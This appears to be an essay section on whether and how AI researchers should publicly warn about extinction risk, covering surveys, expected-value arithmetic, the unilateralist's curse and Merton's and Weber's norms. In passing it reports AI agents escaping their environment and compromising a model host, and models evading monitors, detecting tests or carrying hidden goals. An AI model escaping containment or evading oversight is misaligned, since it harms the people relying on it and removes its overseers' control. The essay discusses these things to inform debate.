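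Extinction and loss of control also need separate probabilities. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 35% chance that AI takes control from people within ten years, and a 25% chance that such a takeover would lead to extinction. Her estimate for extinction is just under 9%. If she says on television that there is a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone, she exaggerates her own estimate almost fourfold. She might also make her estimate depend on how fast AI improves, as the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did for many of its questions in May and June 2026.

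Next, she can separate what she has seen from what people she respects have told her. Some of the evidence is public, and anyone can weigh it. For example, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

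Companies keep other evidence private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, because it might help other companies.

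A researcher who has read the redacted parts has better grounds than an outsider for thinking that AI is speeding up AI research. Reading them doesn't give her better grounds for thinking that the resulting systems would kill people, because that depends on arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, most of which outsiders can assess for themselves. If she presents the whole forecast as inside knowledge, she claims more authority than she has.

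Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. People who chose the same employer for similar reasons and read the same essays will tend to arrive at similar numbers. In an extreme case, Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. If so, the 241 answers are little better evidence than one would be. Ten researchers on one team are more independent than that, but if all ten say 10%, the strength of the evidence still depends on how many of them worked it out for themselves.

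### What surveys of researchers can tell her

She also needs to know what informed people outside her own circle think. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 4,260 responses. When asked what single thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control. When asked to compare AI's benefits with its risks, 87% thought the benefits were at least as great.

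This is decent evidence that the typical AI researcher was not preoccupied with extinction. It is weaker evidence of how likely researchers thought extinction was, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers also date from June and July 2024, before the models that alarmed Coxon and his colleagues.

Selection effects make the result harder to interpret. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed answers from about 4% of them. Of those who replied, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, where few people see unreleased models. The high share of academics may matter less than one would expect, because Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was much the same in industry as in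 academia.

A newer survey found more alarm, with more than half of the AI researchers questioned in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). But someone might want to slow down because they are worried about jobs or cyberattacks, without thinking extinction is likely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is usually cited for probabilities. It reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023, of whom 1,321 answered a general question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

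O'Donovan and colleagues object that the question itself treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the point of view of an "AI-doomer", and he declined the invitation. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. That is a good answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result, but it doesn't help if sceptics like Dietterich read the questions and left. Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias, but it is hard to learn the views of people who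 refused to answer.

Specialists in AI safety give much higher numbers. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field held in February 2026, asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. None of them answered below 5%, which was the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which accounts for some of the difference.

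Selection probably explains much of the rest. Few people who think the risk is negligible spend their careers trying to prevent it, and a conference on existential security is unlikely to invite them. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had chosen to attend the event at Harvard, and its median estimate was around 50% before the event began. On the other hand, safety specialists have thought about the question for longer than most people. People who feared AI from the start may also have avoided becoming AI researchers, so no group's estimates can be treated as neutral.

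In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. This undermines the reassuring view that very capable systems are decades away, but it doesn't show whether they would harm anyone. Kauk notes that specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) differ by roughly a factor of ten on that question.

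A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% should be able to explain what colleagues who put it at 1% have missed. If she can't, she should probably lower her estimate. She might still have good reason to warn people, since few would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing. But the lower estimate would change what she can honestly tell them and weaken the case for very costly remedies.

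### What one voice could change

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. A researcher whose warning reduces that number by one millionth would save 800 lives in expectation, which would easily justify spending an afternoon with a journalist.

But her warning might backfire. It could frighten a government into building superintelligence first, or make a sensible policy look hysterical. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one part in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × 800 − 0.4 × 800, or 160 lives.

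More generally, if *N* people would die, *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the proportion by which one voice changes it, and *b* is the chance of backfiring, the expected number of lives saved is *N* × *p* × *r* × (1 − 2*b*). Small changes to the inputs produce very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe | Effect of one voice | Chance of backfiring | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
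| 10% | 1 part in a million | 0% | 800 |
| 10% | 1 part in a million | 40% | 160 |
| 10% | 1 part in a million | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 part in a million | 60% | −160 |
| 1% | 1 part in a million | 40% | 16 |
| 10% | 1 part in a billion | 40% | 0.16 |

The researcher has some evidence about the chance of catastrophe, however poor, but the other two inputs are invented. She could try to estimate the effect of one voice from the July letter, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed. If the letter reduced the risk by a thousandth, which is also a guess, each signature contributed a little less than one part in a million. The result also depends on what "one part in a million" means. If it means that the probability itself falls by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%, the simplest version of the calculation gives 8,000 lives instead of 800.

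The chance of backfiring matters most, because it determines whether speaking helps or harms. Counting future generations as well as people now alive multiplies every figure in the table by the same enormous factor, so it doesn't tell the researcher whether to speak.

Even so, a researcher can't ignore small chances. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a nuclear engineer would be wrong to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Likewise, a researcher can't excuse her silence merely by saying that one voice seldom changes anything. When the stakes are this high, a small chance of helping is a good reason to find out whether speaking would help, and to put some effort into doing it well.

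Even when extinction is possible, a researcher still has to consider how likely it is and how much a warning would help. Otherwise she runs into a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. A researcher who says that a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction outweighs every promise she has made reasons in much the same way. A colleague who considers the same eight billion lives but assumes that public warnings have a 60% chance of backfiring could conclude that everyone must keep quiet.

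Arguments from tiny probabilities are more convincing when we understand where the probability comes from. One vote rarely decides an election, but we know how votes add up and which candidate each one helps. Nobody knows as much about how warnings add up, or whether a given warning helps or does harm. The argument that the public is entitled to know about the danger avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a warning's expected benefits outweighing its expected harms.

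### When one person can decide for everyone

The sum also assumes that the researcher is the only person deciding. Suppose 20 people at a company have seen the same unpublished result, and that disclosing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this, and anyone who does will disclose the result. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them discloses it is about 64%.

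Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each has to judge whether it is a good idea. Whoever is keenest to act decides for the whole group, and that person has often made a mistake. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a version of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

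Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should talk to each other where they can and give weight to what the group would decide instead of following their own judgement alone. How much weight they should give it depends on how independent their mistakes are. If all 20 people would make the same mistake for the same reason, the chance of a harmful disclosure goes back down to 5%, and consulting one another would not help.

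The unilateralist's curse hardly applies to a warning that many people have already given. One more employee who repeats it may still help or do harm, and people dispute whether more voices from inside the companies matter. But she isn't deciding for everyone, because the warning is already public whether or not she speaks. The July signatories also acted together, which is closer to what Bostrom and his colleagues recommend than a lone announcement.

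New information, such as how a model evaded its monitors or a technique that makes training much faster, is different because one disclosure is enough to spread it and nobody can take it back. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. Before publishing anything like this, a researcher should ask others who have seen it whether they considered disclosing it and why they didn't. If several careful people decided against it, that is evidence she has missed something.

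A majority in favour of silence is less informative when its members could lose money or their jobs by speaking, for example if they own shares in the company. Where any manager can block a disclosure, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because the most cautious person decides and too little comes out. The researcher can often reduce both problems by first telling someone outside the company who can judge the evidence and keep it confidential, such as a regulator.

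### A false alarm and a false reassurance

Early in 1976, a strain of swine flu infected about 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate everyone in the United States, and about 45 million people received the vaccine, starting in October. No pandemic occurred. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and occasionally kill, for every 100,000 people who had it, or about 450 cases in total. The government stopped the campaign in December.

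Small tremors had been frightening people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months when a government commission on major risks met there on 31 March 2009. In a television interview that day, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told residents there was no danger. He added that the tremors were a good sign because they were releasing energy, a view seismologists do not share. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people.

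In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case was about what they had told people, although many newspapers reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge found that 29 of the victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance, when they might otherwise have gone outside after the night's earlier tremors. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld that outcome a year later.

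Comparing 450 cases of illness with 309 deaths doesn't show that reassurance is the more dangerous error, because the earthquake would have killed most of its victims whatever anyone had said. The 29 deaths that the first court attributed to the reassurance are the fairer comparison, and the appeal judges didn't hold the experts responsible even for those. The false alarm reached 45 million people, most of whom came to no harm.

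Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the swine flu campaign for the US government in 1978, criticised officials for treating the choice to make a vaccine and the choice to use it as a single decision. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread beyond Fort Dix. Telling people about the virus was reasonable, and the harm came from committing so early to one remedy. In L'Aquila, officials could also truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that people in old stone houses had good reason to be careful.

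An AI researcher who dismisses a real danger may deprive people of their only chance to prevent it, while the harm from a false alarm depends largely on what she asks for. Philosophers discuss how to weigh such errors under the name of inductive risk. Weighing them seems to justify a warning on much weaker evidence than a permanent ban would need.

### What AI warnings might cost

Some critics think that even a well-founded warning about extinction does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing to people. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to deal with risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about the future. Shendruk likewise calls the 10% figure a distraction. The worry has some merit, because time a minister spends discussing superintelligence can't be spent discussing fraud.

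The available evidence suggests that people can worry about both existential risk and AI's immediate harms. In survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting the country's workforce. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* named inequality and unemployment, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks most likely to stay catastrophic even after sensible precautions.

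This evidence does not measure how legislators divide their time, so the objection could still be right about them. But the objection gives researchers more reason to mention present harms when they are relevant than to keep quiet about extinction.

Warnings could also speed up the race. A government told that AI is powerful enough to end humanity may conclude that it can't let a rival have it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American effort to build one. Something similar could happen with AI. Axios quotes the US Treasury secretary as saying that a pause is impossible "because the Chinese won't pause".

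The race began long ago and silence won't end it, as the usual reply points out, but warnings could still make it worse. A better reply is that the effect depends on what people are told. Hubinger warned about systems that nobody yet knows how to control, unlike the weapon Einstein warned about, which whoever built it could control. A country gains nothing by being first to lose control of such a system, though politicians may not notice the difference.

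The July letter also tried to avoid the problem by asking for restraint that would cover everyone. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. The administration believes in the race and rejected a pause, but it had already held back particular models, which suggests that it can still respond to evidence of danger. Anthropic had to suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do.

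Finally, a public warning can damage credibility. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by 2030, many people will conclude that Coxon was wrong, and they may ignore the next warning even if it is better founded. Shendruk already complains that the 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. A defender can reply that an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, and that experts who stay silent or offer false comfort also lose trust when disaster strikes, as officials did in L'Aquila. That is correct, but few people will remember the arithmetic in 2030. A researcher should therefore make clear when she gives a probability that it is a personal judgement, attach a date to it, and say what she would expect to see by then if she were wrong.

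## Whether speaking out breaks the norm of disinterestedness

When a researcher tells the public that her 10% estimate is a personal judgement, people may reasonably ask what shaped it. She may own shares in an AI company, have a reputation for pessimism to keep up, or work for a charity that tries to prevent extinction. Any of these would seem to conflict with the scientific ideal of disinterestedness, and some scientists think that campaigning violates it whatever her motives are.

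### Merton's four norms

The norm of disinterestedness comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. Nazi Germany had driven out many of its best scientists and claimed that "Aryan" science was superior, and Merton wanted to know what science needs from the society around it. He argued in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that science exists to extend reliable knowledge, and that four norms help it do so.

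Under universalism, scientists should judge a claim by the evidence and not by who makes it. Merton's example was that a Nuremberg decree could not invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia invented by a chemist of Jewish descent. Under communism, which later writers often call communalism, findings belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Under organised scepticism, scientists should suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, even about beliefs that a church or government holds sacred.

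Scientists can follow the remaining norm, disinterestedness, for selfish reasons. Merton thought they had many motives, including curiosity and a wish to help humanity, and he saw no good evidence that they were more honest than other people. He thought science was distinctive in how it controls those motives. A chemist who wants to be famous has to publish, and rivals who would like to prove her wrong can then repeat the experiment. If she invented the data, she risks her career. Even a thoroughly selfish chemist therefore has good reason to report what she found, and most scientists also absorb the norm and feel uncomfortable when they break it.

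Merton believed that this policing had made fraud almost unknown in science, which now looks too optimistic. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024) cites one review in which about 34% of researchers admitted to at least one questionable practice, such as leaving out awkward results, and a later one that put the figure nearer 12.5%. Most of these practices fall short of fraud, but they suggest that the policing misses a lot.

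Merton also saw that disinterestedness depends on the audience. Doctors and lawyers deal mostly with clients who cannot judge their work, while scientists answer mainly to other experts. If a scientist's relationship with the public comes to matter more than her relationship with those experts, she has more opportunity to exaggerate and less reason to fear exposure. Merton pointed out that ordinary people could not check a dictator's pseudo-scientific claims about race any more than they could check a newspaper report that the universe is expanding. His worry that the public cannot check what experts say applies to reassuring experts as much as to alarming ones.

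### How a public stake could distort research

In *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, Bray and von Storch (2014) interpret Merton's norm of disinterestedness to mean that scientists have no emotional or financial attachment to their work and do not campaign for a particular point of view or outcome. Merton's essay itself contains no rule against campaigning.

This stricter reading has a decent argument behind it. Suppose a researcher says on television that people will probably lose control of AI by 2030, and calls for a ban. Before the broadcast, a study showing that models were easier to control than she had thought would have been good news. Afterwards, it would also threaten her reputation and embarrass the campaigners who relied on her. She could protect her position without lying, by looking harder for mistakes in studies that reassure people than in studies that alarm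 them, and hardly anyone watching could tell.

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, whom Bray and von Storch quote, objected that scientists who seek recognition from the public bypass the peers qualified to assess them. She treated this as a breach of organised scepticism rather than disinterestedness, but the worry is much the same.

Some scientists say they have to exaggerate to be heard. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists studying the moon during the Apollo programme and quotes several of them in *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*. One told him that nobody listens to neutral statements, so "the statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in". Another said that a scientist had to be "just outrageous enough" to get a hearing without being dismissed as a crackpot. If AI researchers do the same, someone who privately believes the chance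 of catastrophe is 10% might tell the public it is 20%.

Merton cited the manifesto that ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed in 1914 to defend their country's conduct in the First World War. Scientists on both sides were soon accusing enemy colleagues of incompetence and dishonesty. The practice Merton condemned was judging research by its author's nationality, and a researcher can call for a law on AI without doing anything like that.

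### Caring about people and defending a conclusion

Defenders of advocacy often say that the norm targets private gain. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* describes it as requiring scientific institutions to serve the common enterprise rather than individuals' personal gain. A researcher who gives up a large salary to warn people is hardly seeking private gain.

Showing that a researcher isn't speaking out from greed doesn't exempt her from scrutiny, because Merton thought science had to control generous motives as well as selfish ones. Someone who believes she is saving the world may find it harder to accept contrary evidence than someone motivated only by money.

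Caring about people is different from having a stake in a conclusion. A cancer researcher wants patients to live, and nobody distrusts her results for that reason. If she has spent ten years promoting one drug, we have more reason to check her trial of it. Similarly, an AI researcher who wants humanity to survive would presumably be glad to learn that extinction is unlikely. She acquires a stake in the pessimistic conclusion when she becomes known for it. The same can happen to people who have never campaigned, including academics who have built careers on a theory and sceptics who have spent years calling the danger absurd.

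A second defence is that peers can scrutinise advocates too. Mitroff thought that science advances through conflict, with each scientist defending a theory and attacking everyone else's. One scientist he interviewed said he would not like scientists to be without bias, since many sides of an argument would then go unheard. But this kind of conflict needs opponents who can see the same evidence, and eventually something that settles the dispute. The moon scientists Mitroff studied could test their theories on the rocks that astronauts kept bringing back. Researchers who disagree about superintelligence can test parts of their arguments on present models, but they have no superintelligence to study.

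The norm of communism gives a researcher a reason to speak. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist, left important discoveries unpublished. People admired his modesty, but Merton thought it was seriously misplaced from the standpoint of science as an institution, and that scientists condemn suppressing a discovery even when there is no bad motive. On this view, a safety researcher who withholds an important finding breaks the norms more plainly than one who publishes it and then gives an interview.

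Merton's norm of communism, under which scientific findings belong to everyone, supports publishing a finding but not campaigning for a particular law. He also wrote before Hiroshima and made no exception for knowledge that is dangerous to spread, but AI researchers have to make one.

None of this shows that advocacy by itself breaks the norm. The stronger objection is that advocacy gives a researcher a new stake in the discussion while moving it to an audience that can't check her claims. That objection is much weaker if she also presents her evidence to people who can check it.

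### Do scientists follow the norms?

Critics can't fairly hold AI researchers to a standard that other scientists ignore. Mitroff's research is the best-known evidence that scientists often do ignore it. According to the abstract of *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he spent three and a half years following 42 of the most prestigious scientists studying lunar rocks. He interviewed each of them four times between missions to see whether those with a favourite theory of the moon would give it up when the evidence came back.

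The people Mitroff interviewed kept naming the same three colleagues as the least likely to change their minds, and saw almost no change in the three's positions during the study. They rated these colleagues on ten scales as unusually biased, aggressive and rigid, but also unusually brilliant and creative. Almost all the interviewees laughed at the idea of the dispassionate, unbiased scientist.

Mitroff concluded that each of Merton's norms has a counter-norm that scientists also respect. *Where telescopes cannot (yet) see* (2017) lists the norms and counter-norms side by side. The counter-norm to disinterestedness is that researchers serve their own interests and those of their group. The counter-norm to organised scepticism is organised dogmatism, under which scientists should believe their own findings with utter conviction while doubting everyone else's.

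Merton could have accepted most of this, since he never claimed that individual scientists were impartial. He would have had more trouble with the interviewees' belief that scientists *ought* to be biased. They thought that without strong commitments, scientists would lack the energy to pursue difficult ideas, though Mitroff granted that many of their reasons might be rationalisations. The ratings are also only colleagues' opinions, and Mitroff thought some of those colleagues were envious.

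One interviewee warned that lunar physics was not typical of science, because theorists dominated it and experiments on the moon had until recently been impossible. The study is therefore weaker evidence about fields where experiments are routine, such as chemistry or medicine, but it may be better evidence about people who forecast what a superintelligence would do.

In a larger study, *Normative dissonance in science*, Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007) asked 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health whether they agreed with the norms, whether they followed them, and whether other scientists did. In a talk reported in Olson's *Keynote Address* (2020), the psychologist Brian Nosek said that a substantial majority reported endorsing and following the norms, while an equally substantial majority thought the scientific community routinely abandoned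 them.

These beliefs can't both be accurate, because a community doesn't routinely abandon norms that most of its members follow. Scientists either overrate their own conduct or underrate their colleagues', and we can't tell which from a survey of opinions. But the results suggest that scientists still use the norms to judge behaviour, especially other people's. Anderson and her colleagues also found more counter-normative behaviour in competitive fields. Few fields are more competitive than frontier AI, although a survey of health researchers in 2007 is only indirect evidence about it.

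Support for disinterestedness in particular is weaker. It was the least popular norm in a British survey that Bray and von Storch describe. In that survey, 68% of academics supported expressing their views in public, but only 37% of natural scientists did. Bray and von Storch's own survey of 286 climate scientists, to which only about 7% of those invited replied, found that most tried to keep their personal beliefs out of their work, while answers varied widely on how often they had to follow the funding. Bray and von Storch define disinterestedness as ruling out campaigning, but they didn't ask whether scientists should campaign in any of their four questions about it.

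*Why researchers cut corners* describes a more recent attempt to measure the norms. It began with twenty statements, five for each norm, and used a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer similarly. Three of the norms emerged as recognisable groups, but disinterestedness did not. The statements may have been poor, or researchers may disagree about what the word means. Either way, the surveys don't support the claim that campaigning breaks a rule all scientists accept.

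### Who gains from a warning

Because disinterestedness depends on institutions, a researcher's employer matters more than her character. *Merton Redux*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, interprets Merton's norms as a prescription for organising science so that governments can't bend it to their purposes. AI companies are organised quite differently. They own what their staff discover, outsiders may never see a worrying result, and the colleagues best able to check it often own shares in the company too. A conscientious researcher at such a company can still lack most of the outside checks that Merton thought kept scientists honest.

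Critics draw opposite conclusions from this. Some suspect that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, because investors may take a warning that a product could end the world as evidence that it is extraordinarily powerful. A company can also use such warnings to present itself as careful, or to ask for rules that a small competitor could never afford to follow. Others suspect that staff keep quiet to protect the share price, since a frightened government might ban the product.

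Both suspicions can be right about different people or different warnings. Saying that AI will be immensely powerful probably helps a company that sells it, but an employee's warning that the company can't control what it is building probably doesn't. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million. If alarming publicity raises the company's value by 2%, she gains $40,000. If it leads to a ban that halves the company's value, she loses $1 million. On these invented figures, she could expect to profit from warning people only if the publicity boost were more than 25 times as likely as the ban. An employee who expects no regulation regardless of what she says might still profit from frightening people, so the marketing theory is more plausible for vague warnings than for ones that call for a halt.

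Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, told Mills that he had nothing left to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. That is a good reply to the marketing theory in his case, though his OpenAI shares complicate it. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, fear can serve a company's interests without anyone intending it as marketing, because staff who believe a rival would be reckless can keep building, and being paid, with a clear conscience.

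The theory that employees stay silent to protect the share price is harder to test because silence leaves so little evidence. An employee who says nothing may be protecting the value of her shares, but she may also think the danger is small, or have promised not to discuss her work. Hubinger and Marks show that some staff speak while still employed, but not how many others would speak if they had no shares.

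Safety charities have interests too. An organisation founded to prevent extinction needs donors who think extinction is a serious possibility. If everyone became convinced that the risk was negligible, its staff would lose their jobs, and those who had devoted their careers to the cause would lose a purpose they might value more than a salary. A young researcher seeking a grant can easily guess which conclusions will make her application look important. These interests can shape opinion even if everyone is honest, because funders who fear extinction naturally support people who agree with them, and those people then produce much of the expert opinion that the funders read.

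The charities' funders may also have money in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, invested in the same round. A critic could say that such people profit from the race they warn about. Yet Tallinn signed the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, even though a pause would have held back a company he had invested in.

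People who dismiss the danger are no more disinterested than those who warn of it. Some work for companies that sell AI, some invest in them, and academics who study AI's present harms compete with safety researchers for grants and ministers' attention. If having an interest were enough to discredit a speaker, almost everyone in the debate would be discredited.

Under the norm of universalism, people should judge an argument by its evidence, whoever makes it, so they shouldn't dismiss a warning because of the researcher's motives. This rule is easiest to follow when the evidence is public. When a researcher says she has seen something alarming but can't show it to anyone, her listeners have only her word, and they are right to ask what she stands to gain.

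### What a researcher can do and a reader can check

A researcher who speaks out can begin by disclosing her interests. If she works for a company, she can say whether she owns shares or options in any AI company, including a former employer, and roughly how much of her wealth they make up. If she works for a charity, she can name its main funders and say whether they invest in AI. Readers can check some of this against public records, and can notice if she mentions giving up a salary but doesn't mention that she kept her shares.

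Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, however, and may make it worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI researcher who has announced her shareholdings may similarly feel free to push her case harder.

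She can also publish her evidence, so that readers depend less on her honesty. Ideally she would include the test she ran, the results that didn't fit and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. One of Mitroff's interviewees admitted that scientists subconsciously give less priority to data that goes against them. Registered reports, which Nosek recommends, are one remedy. A journal reviews a study's design before anyone knows the result, and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. A safety team could do something similar by publishing its test and its prediction before running the test on a new model.

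A researcher's employer may refuse to let her publish her evidence, or the details may be too dangerous to release. A company can also publish selectively, and a reader who sees five tests with alarming results can't tell whether fifty others found nothing alarming. Even if all the data are public, her interests can still influence how she argues from the behavior of present models to the risk of extinction.

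A researcher who says in advance what would change her mind will find it harder to protect her conclusion later. She might say that she would halve her estimate of the probability of catastrophe if outside teams could reliably detect hidden goals that other researchers deliberately trained into models. Readers can check two years later whether the teams succeeded and, if so, whether she halved her estimate.

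A determined researcher can still choose a condition so vague or remote that nobody could ever hold her to it. She may also use her theory to explain away reassuring results. If models can detect tests, one that behaves well might be safe, or it might behave well only because it is being tested. That is a legitimate scientific worry, but if she can dismiss every reassuring result this way, her belief no longer depends on the tests. She should say which result would count against it even if models can detect tests.

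Finally, the researcher can invite hostile review by choosing critics who want to prove her wrong, showing them everything she is allowed to show and letting them publish without her approval. This comes closest to the scrutiny Merton had in mind, and readers can easily check who the reviewers were, who paid them and whether anyone could veto their report. The review is mostly for show if she picks weak critics or her employer binds them to secrecy.

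Even a fair review may do little to settle disagreement about the risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI debate the risk with sceptics for several weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1%. Much of the disagreement came from different expectations about the longer term, which no evidence available during the project could resolve.

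## Separating what the science shows from what politics decides

Even if those forecasters had agreed on a number, they could still have disagreed about what governments should do. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% can want opposite laws, because one would accept that risk in return for faster medical progress and the other wouldn't. Some scientists conclude that a researcher should report her estimate and leave the policy to politicians. They can appeal to the German sociologist Max Weber, who wanted scholars to keep factual findings apart from judgements about what ought to be done, a demand known as value-freedom. But Weber left researchers a good deal of room to speak.

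### Values may choose the question

In 1904 Weber, Werner Sombart and Edgar Jaffé took over a journal of social science and social policy. Most of its regular contributors wanted to improve the lives of workers. Weber explained the new editors' position in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904).

Weber accepted that scholars choose what to study according to their values. Nobody can describe even a small piece of reality completely, so researchers pick out the parts that matter to them. A safety researcher investigates whether AI models deceive their testers because she cares about what would happen if they did. Once she has chosen the question, though, her values must not determine the answer. Weber's test was whether a reader in China who rejected his ideals would still have to accept his proof. Similarly, someone who would welcome machines replacing humanity should be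 able to repeat the researcher's experiment and get the same result.

Weber also thought that science could help people decide what to do. If someone has a goal, a scientist can tell her which means would work, what else they would cause and what she would have to give up. The scientist can also point out when her aims conflict. For example, an executive who says that human survival comes first, and also that his company must never fall behind, may have to choose between the two. A researcher can tell him so without choosing for him. "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do," Weber wrote, because weighing one value against another is up to the person who acts.

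Weber denied that a moderate position is truer than an extreme one "even by a hair's breadth", so a researcher who recommends light regulation of AI has no more scientific authority than one who recommends a ban. He also pointed out that doing nothing favours some values over others, just as acting does. And he rejected the view that objectivity requires moral indifference. Contributors could state their ideals in his journal if they told readers which standards they were applying and made clear where their science ended and their political opinions began.

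Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but people still disagree about values when they decide how much money, freedom or medical progress to give up for a small reduction in the risk of extinction from AI. Weber saw a similar problem in less extreme cases. On some practical questions, such as factory inspection and relief for the poor, people seem to agree about the goal and disagree only about the means. He thought this apparent agreement disappears when the discussion turns to broader policy.

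### What Weber kept out of the lecture room

Weber returned to the subject in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in Munich in November 1917. He told them that politics has no place in the lecture room, partly because it would be unfair to them. Students had to attend a professor's course for the sake of their careers and listen in silence, so a professor who preached politics to them was showing courage where nobody could oppose him. Weber said that prophets and demagogues should go out into the streets, where people can answer back. He also said that taking a clear stand was one's "damned duty" at a political meeting.

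More fundamentally, he believed that people's ultimate values conflict in ways no science can resolve, so no professor can prove a political position scientifically.

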